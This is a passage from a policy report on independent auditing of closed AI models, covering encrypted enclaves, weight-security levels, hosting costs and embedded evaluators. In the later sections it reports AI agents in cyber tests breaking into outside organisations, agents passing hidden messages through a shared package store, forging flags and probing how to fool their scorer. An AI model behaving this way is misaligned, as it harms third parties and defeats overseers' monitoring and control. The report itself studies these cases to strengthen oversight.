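The evaluation used a single H100 on Google's cloud, with an Intel main processor. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from encryption below 5%, a figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which sells the H100. They report no measurement of their own. A description of the hardware can also reveal limits on a secret model's size. If all of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's weights were in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory at once, at two bytes each, the model has at most 40 billion of them.

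Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state on Google's behalf in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the model's responses either. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses.

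Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The technical paper gives little more detail about this test. It does not report the model's scores on either set of prompts, so it provides evidence about the method but not the model's safety.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret |
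| Questions | Five rows of a public biology set | Private prompts from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Enclave | H100 on Microsoft's cloud | One H100 on Google's cloud |
| What did the evaluator see of the model? | Its full architecture | Its responses, and probably part of its code |
| What did the developer see of the test? | The evaluation code | Not the prompts or responses |
| Who verified the attestation? | Microsoft and Nvidia services | Google's services |

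Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 system fell short of its design. Some of Google's private code ran in the enclave although AVERI could not inspect it and the software could not check it against the approved list. To avoid this, Google would have had to rewrite much of the model's code to use only public functions, and the team decided that this was too much work for the project. Google told AVERI about the private code, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

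The team also could not fully reproduce the operating system that ran inside the enclave. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can produce an identical copy. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

AVERI was trying to keep the prompts from Google, but its assurance that they were safe relied on Google's own code, operating system build and verification service. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts. This protection is stronger than a promise not to retain them, because Google would have had to subvert a system that other people had partly inspected, but it falls well short of a guarantee that holds whatever Google does.

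### Google's several roles

Google owned the asset and also ran the cloud. In Marlow's case, this would be like storing the loan records in a data centre that Marlow owns, with locks that Marlow certifies.

The answers to the six questions about neutrality are mixed. The only copy of the model outside Google's ordinary systems was in an encrypted enclave on Google's cloud, and Google could presumably have stopped the machine. Trask and colleagues describe no procedure for a critic to apply to run the next evaluation. Both parties had to approve the code, but AVERI received and judged the responses itself, so Google could not review them before AVERI did.

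Whoever starts the enclave pays for it, and the paper does not say who started it. OpenMined has multi-year support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and lists Google among its early funders. The enclave keeps nothing after a test, so AVERI would need Google's agreement to repeat the evaluation.

The parties published their account together. Of its 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. Four are from AVERI. The paper does not describe what would have happened if AVERI had wanted to publish a result that Google disputed.

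Some of these problems are easy to fix. The 2024 pilot used a cloud that belonged to neither party, and OpenMined says anyone can run the service that verifies the attestation. Google and AVERI could use a university's machines and an independent verifier. AVERI would then rely less on Google, though Google would have to agree to send its weights to an enclave in someone else's building.

### Reading the model's internals

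The Gemini evaluations were benchmark runs in which AVERI sent prompts and read the responses. This is black-box access with better privacy. AVERI did not record activations, fine-tune the model or change its internals, so the evaluations do not show that white-box research on a secret model is possible in an enclave.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested whether an enclave could run the UK AI Security Institute's software for recording a model's activations. Tlaie ran the test with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 processors. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks.

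McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that encryption made this work 33–38% slower. They published the result for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, but the figures don't make the product look good.

Encryption slows the traffic between the main processor and the GPU but has little effect on the GPU's own calculations. Normally the main processor records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token, and the GPU replays them on a single command. Saving activations requires running a small program at each layer, which a replay would skip, so the main processor has to send every instruction separately across the encrypted link.

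In one set of timings, an ordinary run without encryption took 0.445 seconds. Recording activations raised this to 1.567 seconds, and adding encryption raised it to 2.168 seconds. The full experiment took nearly five times as long as the ordinary run, mostly because it could not use the replay. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could keep the replay for layers the researcher is not studying. Even without this improvement, the delay would be tolerable for many audits.

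Deciding what the researcher may take out of the enclave is a harder problem. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would let evaluators study a model's internal signals without seeing its weights, and controls on what leaves the enclave. Somebody still has to set those controls, which would restrict research in much the same way as the limits a closed model would need on NDIF.

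### What a host would still have to do

Trask and colleagues found that the human work of legal agreements and code review has replaced hardware speed as the main bottleneck. They do not say how long either took, though the timings from the 2024 pilot also suggest this. An enclave can keep secrets in place of a neutral host, but it does not do most of the host's other work.

Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the model owner could refuse any research question. They suggest legislation that would require owners to accept important projects. A host could select those projects, but it could not make owners take part without such a law.

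A neutral host could save the most time on code review. Few small charities can afford an engineer who understands both enclaves and the code that runs a large AI model. A host could review the software once for everybody and publish the approved hashes, and reproducible builds would let others check that the hashes match the public code. Companies may also do part of this work for their own customers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for a commercial service that protects users' data, the model or both.

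The host would also have to make sure that the developer supplied the right model. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that auditors in an enclave know they are testing the correct weights. But a hash, like a hosted copy, cannot show on its own that the public product uses the same weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. Developers would have to publish the identifier of the version they sell, and an outsider would have to check it.

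Disputes are harder to settle when each side keeps its secrets. Suppose the researchers find that Marlow's model rejects more applicants from poor districts, and Marlow replies that the invented applications were unrealistic. Attestation can prove that the agreed program ran on the agreed inputs, but it cannot show whether the applications were realistic. If the researchers publish the applications as evidence, Marlow can prepare for the next test. A referee whom both sides trust could read them in private and report whether the objection is sound. The neutral intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues described is therefore needed again after the test.

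The public has a similar problem, because outsiders cannot judge a secret test. Bicakci stresses that attestation shows which software processed which input, but not whether the judgement was fair or correct. Bucknall and colleagues propose that an accreditation body could approve competent evaluators, while less sensitive tests stay open to scrutiny. A host could do this, and could also set publication rules in advance, including how long a developer may check a draft for secrets. Human review of outputs would still be useful wherever researchers take away more than a few scores.

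A host that did only this work would never need to hold the weights. Developers would have less reason to refuse it, and a university could more easily afford to do this work than to run a secure computing centre. But if a developer disliked one result and declined the next test, the host would have no copy of the model to test.

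## What it would take to move a frontier model to an outside host

A host that kept a copy of a model's weights could continue testing the model after its developer refused further tests. But the host would have to protect the weights from theft by criminals and foreign governments, run the model on expensive machines, and prevent it from attacking anyone. These demands are greatest for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

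### Five levels of protection against theft

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defined five security levels (SLs) for model weights, and other researchers have since adopted them. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a system at that level would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins with a second proof of identity, ordinary cloud security |
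| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, few and monitored copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Dedicated machines, an interface that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
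| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Everything above, with stricter measures |

RAND based the levels partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts agreed much more about what ordinary criminals can do than about what states can. RAND offers its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard.

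In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. She noted that none of this is public, so outsiders can't check it. If she was roughly right, a host could have matched the security of many developers at the time without being as secure as an intelligence agency. A developer handing over its best model would still probably want at least SL3.

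That level is awkward for a host because it requires protection against insiders. A developer can lower the risk by letting fewer employees near the weights, as RAND recommends, but a host's purpose is to give more people access. RAND's other main protection is an interface that lets authorised users work with the weights but not easily copy them. This would suit what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on a model indirectly without copying its parameters. But RAND wants the interface to offer only simple forms of access, and researchers who study a model's internals often need more.

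SL4's limit on how fast data can leave would also affect them. At one megabyte a second, for example, the researcher who wanted 66 gigabytes of activations from her true and false statements could download them in about 18 hours. A thief could still steal a two-terabyte model, but it would take 23 days, giving the host's staff time to notice.

Thieves may also want the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's levels to cover techniques and design knowledge. Weights can reveal some of these methods, and a host's engineers would probably learn more while installing and fixing the developer's software.

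Know-how is harder to guard than a file because people can give it away in a conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing it so that few people know the whole. At the two highest levels, their measures include vetting staff to government standards and restricting researchers' travel and communication. An organisation might need a government's help with some of these measures. A university could hardly impose such rules on visiting academics and still expect them to publish freely.

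### What each kind of access makes possible

RAND's levels describe attackers, while a taskforce run by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, examined the risks of giving evaluators legitimate access. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluation organisations, governments and cybersecurity. Google supported the project, but the report does not necessarily represent Google's views.

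Their Access–Risk Matrix compares seven kinds of access with eight risks. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means that the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means that it contributes little or only indirectly. Four of the seven matter most for a host, and a dash marks a combination that the taskforce did not rate:

| Risk | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing internals | Access to computing infrastructure |
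|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rebuilding it from its methods | Low | Medium | – | Low |
| Tampering with it | – | – | High | Medium |
| Getting round its safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Using it to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
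| Access that outlasts its permission | Medium | – | High | High |

Someone who can read a model's weights may be able to copy them, or may leave them in badly configured storage by mistake. Someone who can change the model's internals could remove the safeguards or plant a hidden fault. Access to the machines is rated high risk for stolen logins and lingering access, partly because it is the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke.

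The medium rating for theft through computing infrastructure seems too low for a full host, because whoever runs the machines can usually reach the files on them. The matrix rates each kind of access separately, but a full host would have all four. If we take the highest rating in each row, a full host would score high on seven of the eight risks and medium on rebuilding the model from its methods.

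However, a host could carry less risk from tampering than the developer's own systems. Hurel and colleagues worry that a change to a model would affect everyone who uses it afterwards. If a researcher damaged the host's copy, the public product would be unaffected, and the host could reload the original.

They call their ratings "merely indicative". The ratings come from expert judgement, published research and known incidents. Some of the threats are still hypothetical, and most of the examples do not involve outside evaluators. The matrix can help a host decide which protections to build first, but a developer cannot use it to estimate how likely it is to lose its model, because the ratings do not measure how often attacks happen.

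The staff of a research enclave would recognize many of the suggested protections, including screening people, logging their sessions, preventing exports and making logins expire automatically.

In one of their examples, Meta distributed a language model called LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. RAND counts this as one of at most two known cases in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly.

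Meta had vetted the researchers and then sent them the file, much as ICPSR does with its secure downloads. The leak is therefore good evidence against releasing copies to approved people, but much weaker evidence against a host that keeps the file and lets researchers work on it remotely.

RAND's other possible case is more worrying for a host. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that one of its models had leaked and said an employee of an early customer was responsible. The customer had the model with Mistral's permission, as a host would, and a single employee was able to leak it.

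### Processors and cost

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) gives a good idea of what a public institution would need to run a large model. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the centre's new service for running AI models, which uses machines that each have four graphics processors, with 96 gigabytes of memory per processor.

The hypothetical model with a trillion weights, which takes up two terabytes, would need at least 21 of these processors. Each machine holds four, so the host would use six machines, with 24 processors and 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total. That leaves 304 gigabytes for activations and the conversations in progress.

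Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would halve the model to 1,000 gigabytes. It would then fit on three machines, with 152 gigabytes to spare. But this rounds the weights, which changes the model slightly, so an auditor would need to know whether the developer rounds the public version in the same way.

CSCS has more than 2,500 machines in its main system but has set aside only about a dozen for this service. The two-byte version would take up half of that dozen. The rest of the system mostly runs large calculations that wait in a queue and then finish, whereas a hosted model has to stay loaded even when nobody is using it.

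Running 24 processors all year would cost a host about $631,000, at an assumed price of $3 an hour each. NAIRR's operations centre gets $7 million a year for all its work, so a public programme of that size could probably afford the processors for one such model. Keeping the previous version loaded as well, so that researchers could compare the two, would double the cost. Developers rarely disclose the size of their models, and a larger model would cost more.

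Speed is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to an audit. CSCS runs Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, and the version with 70 billion weights took an average of 5.84 seconds per request before any tuning. At that rate, it could answer 12,000 test prompts from a benchmark like AILuminate one at a time in under 20 hours. A trillion-weight model could be slower, but a host could process many prompts at once.

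Making several machines work as one is harder. Conciatore and colleagues tried to run GLM-5, a large open-weight model, on two machines with eight processors, but requests timed out because the ordinary network between the machines was too slow. They also tried a ready-made package from Nvidia, but no version for GLM-5 worked with the machines' main processors. They expect a faster connection to solve the first problem, so these are engineering difficulties that a host could overcome. But CSCS employs specialists in large computers, and the model and its code were public, whereas a host with a secret model could not simply ask other users for help.

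### The developer's software, updates and staff

The host would also need software to run the model. The developer may want to keep its own software secret, as Google did with some of its code in the Gemini test.

A host could accept the developer's software as a sealed package, or the developer could convert the model to run on vLLM, the free software that CSCS uses. The sealed package would be quicker to install, and the model would probably behave as it does in the public product. But the host could not fully check what the package did, and researchers could study the model's internals only where the developer had provided access. With a converted model, researchers could see how their experiments worked, but the host would learn the model's architecture. Someone would also have to show that the converted model gave the same answers as the original.

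Every new version would raise these problems again. A connection of ten gigabits a second could carry a two-terabyte file in about 27 minutes, but the host would then have to confirm that the file had arrived intact, install any new software, repeat its security checks and make sure that researchers' existing experiments still ran. Storing old versions on disk is cheap, so the host could keep them all and load one when somebody needed it.

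Staff could cost more than processors. From SL2 upwards, RAND expects qualified security staff to be available at all times. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. Assuming each costs the host $200,000 a year, the total would be $1 million. That covers a single post and excludes the engineers who run the model and the people who review outputs. For SL3, RAND also wants a team with experience of sophisticated, persistent attackers, and a university would compete with AI companies to hire them.

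### A computing centre that cannot read the data

A university could rent machines from a centre such as CSCS instead of buying its own, but the centre's staff might then be able to read the model's weights. CSCS has designed what it calls a Trusted Computing Environment to prevent this, mainly for medical research with identifiable patient records.

CSCS supplies the machines, storage and network, and separates them from those of its other users. The institution that owns the data installs and runs all the software, including the system that decides who can log in. It encrypts the stored data and everything that travels in or out, and it alone holds the keys to the stored data. No outside body has yet assessed and certified the design, and CSCS does not consider it ready for sensitive work until one does.

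For an AI model, neutrality would depend on who took the institution's place. If the developer held the keys and ran the software, CSCS would only supply the machines, and the developer could shut researchers out at any time. If a university held the keys under an agreement with the developer, the university would be the neutral host. It could run a model far too large for its own machines without revealing the weights to CSCS.

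The design that Conciatore and colleagues describe encrypts data on disk and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt a model's weights to use them. Someone who controlled the machine might be able to read the weights from its memory. This gap matters more for a model than for records in storage. A hardware enclave could close it, with some loss of speed and convenience.

### Keeping the model in

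Data archives only have to stop people from taking records out, but an organization that hosts a frontier model also has to stop the model from reaching other computers. This is a real danger when researchers give a model tools and let it work by itself for hours, as they do in tests of hacking ability.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the cases went back to April and that the test environments were misconfigured. The contractor Irregular ran some of these environments. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on the security levels, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A firm with expertise in preventing the theft of models can therefore still fail to contain one.

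OpenAI had a larger failure that same month. During one of its cyber tests, agents (models working with tools) broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In August, METR, an evaluation organisation, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

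Both developers know their models better than any host would, and they still missed what was happening. A host would need to check that its environment was cut off before each test, watch the model throughout, and have someone on duty with the authority to stop the test. Its agreement with the developer would also have to settle who compensates a third party if the model gets out.

In August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations. A single escape from a university could similarly affect other researchers, if it led developers to withdraw their models from every host.

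A host could avoid most of this risk by starting with experiments that need no tools, such as the Louvre experiment. The host could run these on machines with no route to the internet except the channel that returns results. It could leave tests of hacking and long independent tasks to specialised facilities. But it could then provide little evidence about some of the most serious risks, because those tests measure a model's ability to act on other computers.

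### Closed weights that other organisations already hold

Developers sometimes let other organisations run their closed models. RAND treats this as one of the five main settings where weights need protection.

Commercial clouds are the most common outside hosts. Anthropic, for example, sells access to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. According to its documentation, Amazon copies each provider's model and software into accounts that Amazon staff run and the provider cannot enter. Amazon therefore controls the working copy, including the access keys. Customers can send prompts and fine-tune some models, but they cannot study a closed model's internals. Microsoft has a similar role for OpenAI's models on Azure.

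Amazon and Microsoft are not neutral hosts. Both have invested heavily in the developers whose models they run, and both earn money from customers who use those models. They can also afford large security teams and could pay damages if something went wrong. A university could not offer a developer investment, customers, a large security team or compensation for damages.

Governments have obtained closed models for their own isolated systems. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. Microsoft ran the cloud, and officials could use the model to analyse secret documents. Nothing in the report suggested that Microsoft had handed over the keys to the weights or let independent researchers examine the weights.

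Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, is closer to a research host. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. By the end of the year, OpenAI said the model was deployed there. Scientists from Los Alamos and two other national laboratories could use it in their research.

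OpenAI's announcement did not specify who would hold the encryption keys or whether the laboratory's staff could inspect the weights. It presented the model as a tool for research in areas such as energy and nuclear security, and did not offer the model to outside researchers for an audit. The laboratory belongs to a government department with long experience of protecting nuclear secrets, which few academic hosts could match.

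Google went further in 2025, when it began to offer Gemini on machines in customers' own buildings, including machines with no outside connection. Nvidia said that hardware enclaves on its processors would hide the customer's prompts and protect the model from unauthorised access. A customer can therefore keep the weights on its own premises without being able to read them.

Developers have already accepted outside copies when a large customer, a cloud partner or a government wanted one, so they can't easily argue that a copy must never leave their buildings. But in none of these cases did the developer publicly offer to let independent researchers examine the model's internals. An academic host would be asking for more access than these customers get, while offering less money and weaker security.

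### Is another copy worth the risk?

The strongest argument against an outside host is that it gives thieves a second target. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the main ways to get around an organisation's defences, and advises developers to keep all copies of their weights on a few controlled systems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves have a 2% chance of stealing a model from its developer in a given year and a 5% chance of stealing it from a host with weaker security. If the two risks are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one copy that year is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9%. Adding the host more than triples the risk of theft, even though the host would probably keep its own copy safe for years.

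If the host keeps the copy for only three months, its own risk falls to about 1.3% and the combined risk to 3.2%. The increase in the developer's risk is then much smaller, and a host with better security could reduce it further, but the audit would still have to give the public something worthwhile in return.

A time limit works best if the host can make its copy of the weights useless at the end. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, but the file remains after a login expires. If the host stored the weights only in encrypted form, destroying every copy of the key would make the file and any stolen encrypted copies unreadable. This would not help if someone had already taken a decrypted copy.

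A short deposit could hurt research, though, because an automatic deadline could cut off an inconvenient study as Marlow Credit's withdrawal did, but without anyone having to decide on it. The host could instead keep a sealed, encrypted copy on a disk with no network connection and give half of the key to the developer and half to an independent referee. The copy would need no processors in storage. Together they could reopen it if somebody disputed a result, but the agreement would have to state when the developer must hand over its half of the key.

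Moving an older model instead would also lower the stakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months. If that trend still holds, a rival could match a 16-month-old model with about a quarter of the computing power its developer used, so stealing it would save the rival much less. The danger to the public may not fall as fast, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so two years later.

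Researchers could use an older model to develop methods, repeat published experiments and check a developer's past safety claims, but not to decide whether the next model was safe to release. A host that received only retired models would be valuable to historians and scientists, but it would get the models too late for most audits.

A developer could also deposit a limited checkpoint, such as a version saved before the last stages of training, or one from which it had removed dangerous knowledge. Such a checkpoint would suit a study of how a model learns to flatter its users. It would be a poor substitute for the finished model in an audit, because the final training may add the behaviour the auditor is looking for. If the developer had removed knowledge of weapons, the auditor could not find out how much of it the original model contained.

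Which version to host therefore depends on what it will be used for. An older model or a limited checkpoint would be enough for much academic research, and a host could begin with those while it proved its security. An audit of a new model needs the complete current version, at least for a few months, and developers have the most reason to keep that version in-house.

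## Where outside audits took place in 2026

Auditors can also work at the developer's offices. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's offices. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies for longer periods. In both arrangements the developer keeps the weights, so nobody has to build a second secure computing centre. But the developer chooses the auditors and decides what they can see.

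### Six days at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An agent proves it has solved an exercise by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some exercises were impossible because nobody could exploit the software flaw the agent had to use.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents given impossible exercises discovered they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages they all used. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags. But they believed, apparently wrongly, that the scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to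 find out how the scorer worked.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the inquiry. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use it in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* to show how little authority outside auditors have. The team had six days and seven agreed questions, it could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR's report confirms these limits, but its details make the inquiry look more thorough than the paper's summary does.

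The visit was originally planned for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited the team back twice in August after the team's draft reports raised questions about the data. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. By the third visit it had about 1,300, covering the vast majority of agents that had used the main message board. The extra visits also let the team correct mistakes. It had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of one of the agents' projects, but learned on the last visit that it was an agent's name.

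METR's team could also check whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. The team had two records from the start, though both came from OpenAI, while researchers who used Facebook's faulty dataset had to find a second record themselves.

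The limit to seven questions mattered more, because it excluded topics that a regulator would probably have wanted to ask about first. Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added one on whether the exercises had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its own investigation and planned fixes were good enough. It also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May and their later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

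The team could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. That seems a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it kept the team from testing whether the model would do so again. Splitting the decryption key between OpenAI and an independent referee would have kept that test possible.

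According to METR, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the team's conclusions except where noted in the report. The private version of the report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the team paraphrased some of the others.

More worryingly, METR admits that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it depended on OpenAI and other developers for future invitations, so it still felt something like the pressure on Marlow's admissions panel.

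Goyal and colleagues call this the sole external investigation, which is a slight overstatement. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. However, CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI rather than conducting an independent inquiry.

The inquiry also needed a lot of computing. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. That is nearly two-thirds of the estimated cost of running a trillion-weight model's processors for a year. The reading agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents under investigation. METR warns that its reading agents made errors and that the researchers often had to rely on them anyway. A host with its own computing budget could have chosen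 another developer's model, if OpenAI had allowed that model to process the transcripts.

Otherwise, a host with copies of OpenAI's public models could have contributed little. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it would probably never have reached a host. Most of the evidence was in OpenAI's logs. The inquiry took place because OpenAI agreed to it. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger the reporting duty in California's AI safety law, SB 53. The law covers a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and excludes a model's behavior during evaluations.

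### Evaluators who work inside the developer

An embedded evaluator would stay longer and see more than METR's team did. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes outsiders with access comparable to an employee's, who observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to staff. They could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. A host that receives only finished models cannot do these things.

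Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. Six days later Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as a partner, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

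AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that do no other significant business with one, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. The second condition could be hard for a large consultancy like Accenture to meet, because it helps companies deploy AI and may want to work with the developers whose models it recommends.

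Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would cover its own costs. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing company money does not remove those ties, though the ties alone do not show that METR has favoured Anthropic.

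OpenAI's programme began with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to control them or their successors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months.
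- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on site.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

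ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will get some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the evaluation. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Few hosts could obtain all of these. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

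Many safety researchers thought the access fell short of what Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

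OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but says the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He seems right, since ordinary employees can talk to colleagues without a list. This limit matters less for Transluce, which can review a set of tests without much informal conversation with staff, than for anyone trying to learn whether managers ignored a warning.

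### The argument over publication

Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should publish key findings without the developer's editorial control, and OpenAI had also endorsed editorial independence. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

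Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports but would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Apollo went further and secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

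The developers' main worry is that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another would have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. The data archive ICPSR also has someone in the room while researchers use its most sensitive records, but that person works for the archive. Under the second proposal, OpenAI employees would watch an evaluator investigate their own company, and their colleagues might hesitate to tell her anything.

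The companies have a real problem, because facts about how a model works can matter both to rivals and to anyone judging its risks. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A neutral host would face the same overlap, but it could let a referee decide on disputed passages. A contract that Reuters saw instead bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

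These arrangements give the developer most of the powers in the six questions about neutrality.

| | METR's inquiry | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who admits evaluators? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who reviews outputs? | OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential information | Probably Anthropic |
| Who pays? | METR, apart from the API credits | Unclear, though METR takes no money from AI companies | Anthropic, for now |
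| Who can end access? | Probably OpenAI | Probably OpenAI | Probably Anthropic |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to redaction | Assessors, subject to redaction | Anthropic may approve reports by new evaluators |

### What governments can ask for

Governments can test models too, and some have more power than a charity to require tests. In the United States the tests are voluntary. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported in August 2026 that the administration had briefed a few companies on a new framework for government reviews of advanced models but would not publish it. Companies that were not briefed may not volunteer for a process they know little about. The public also cannot check the framework to see who runs the model during a review or who may see the results.

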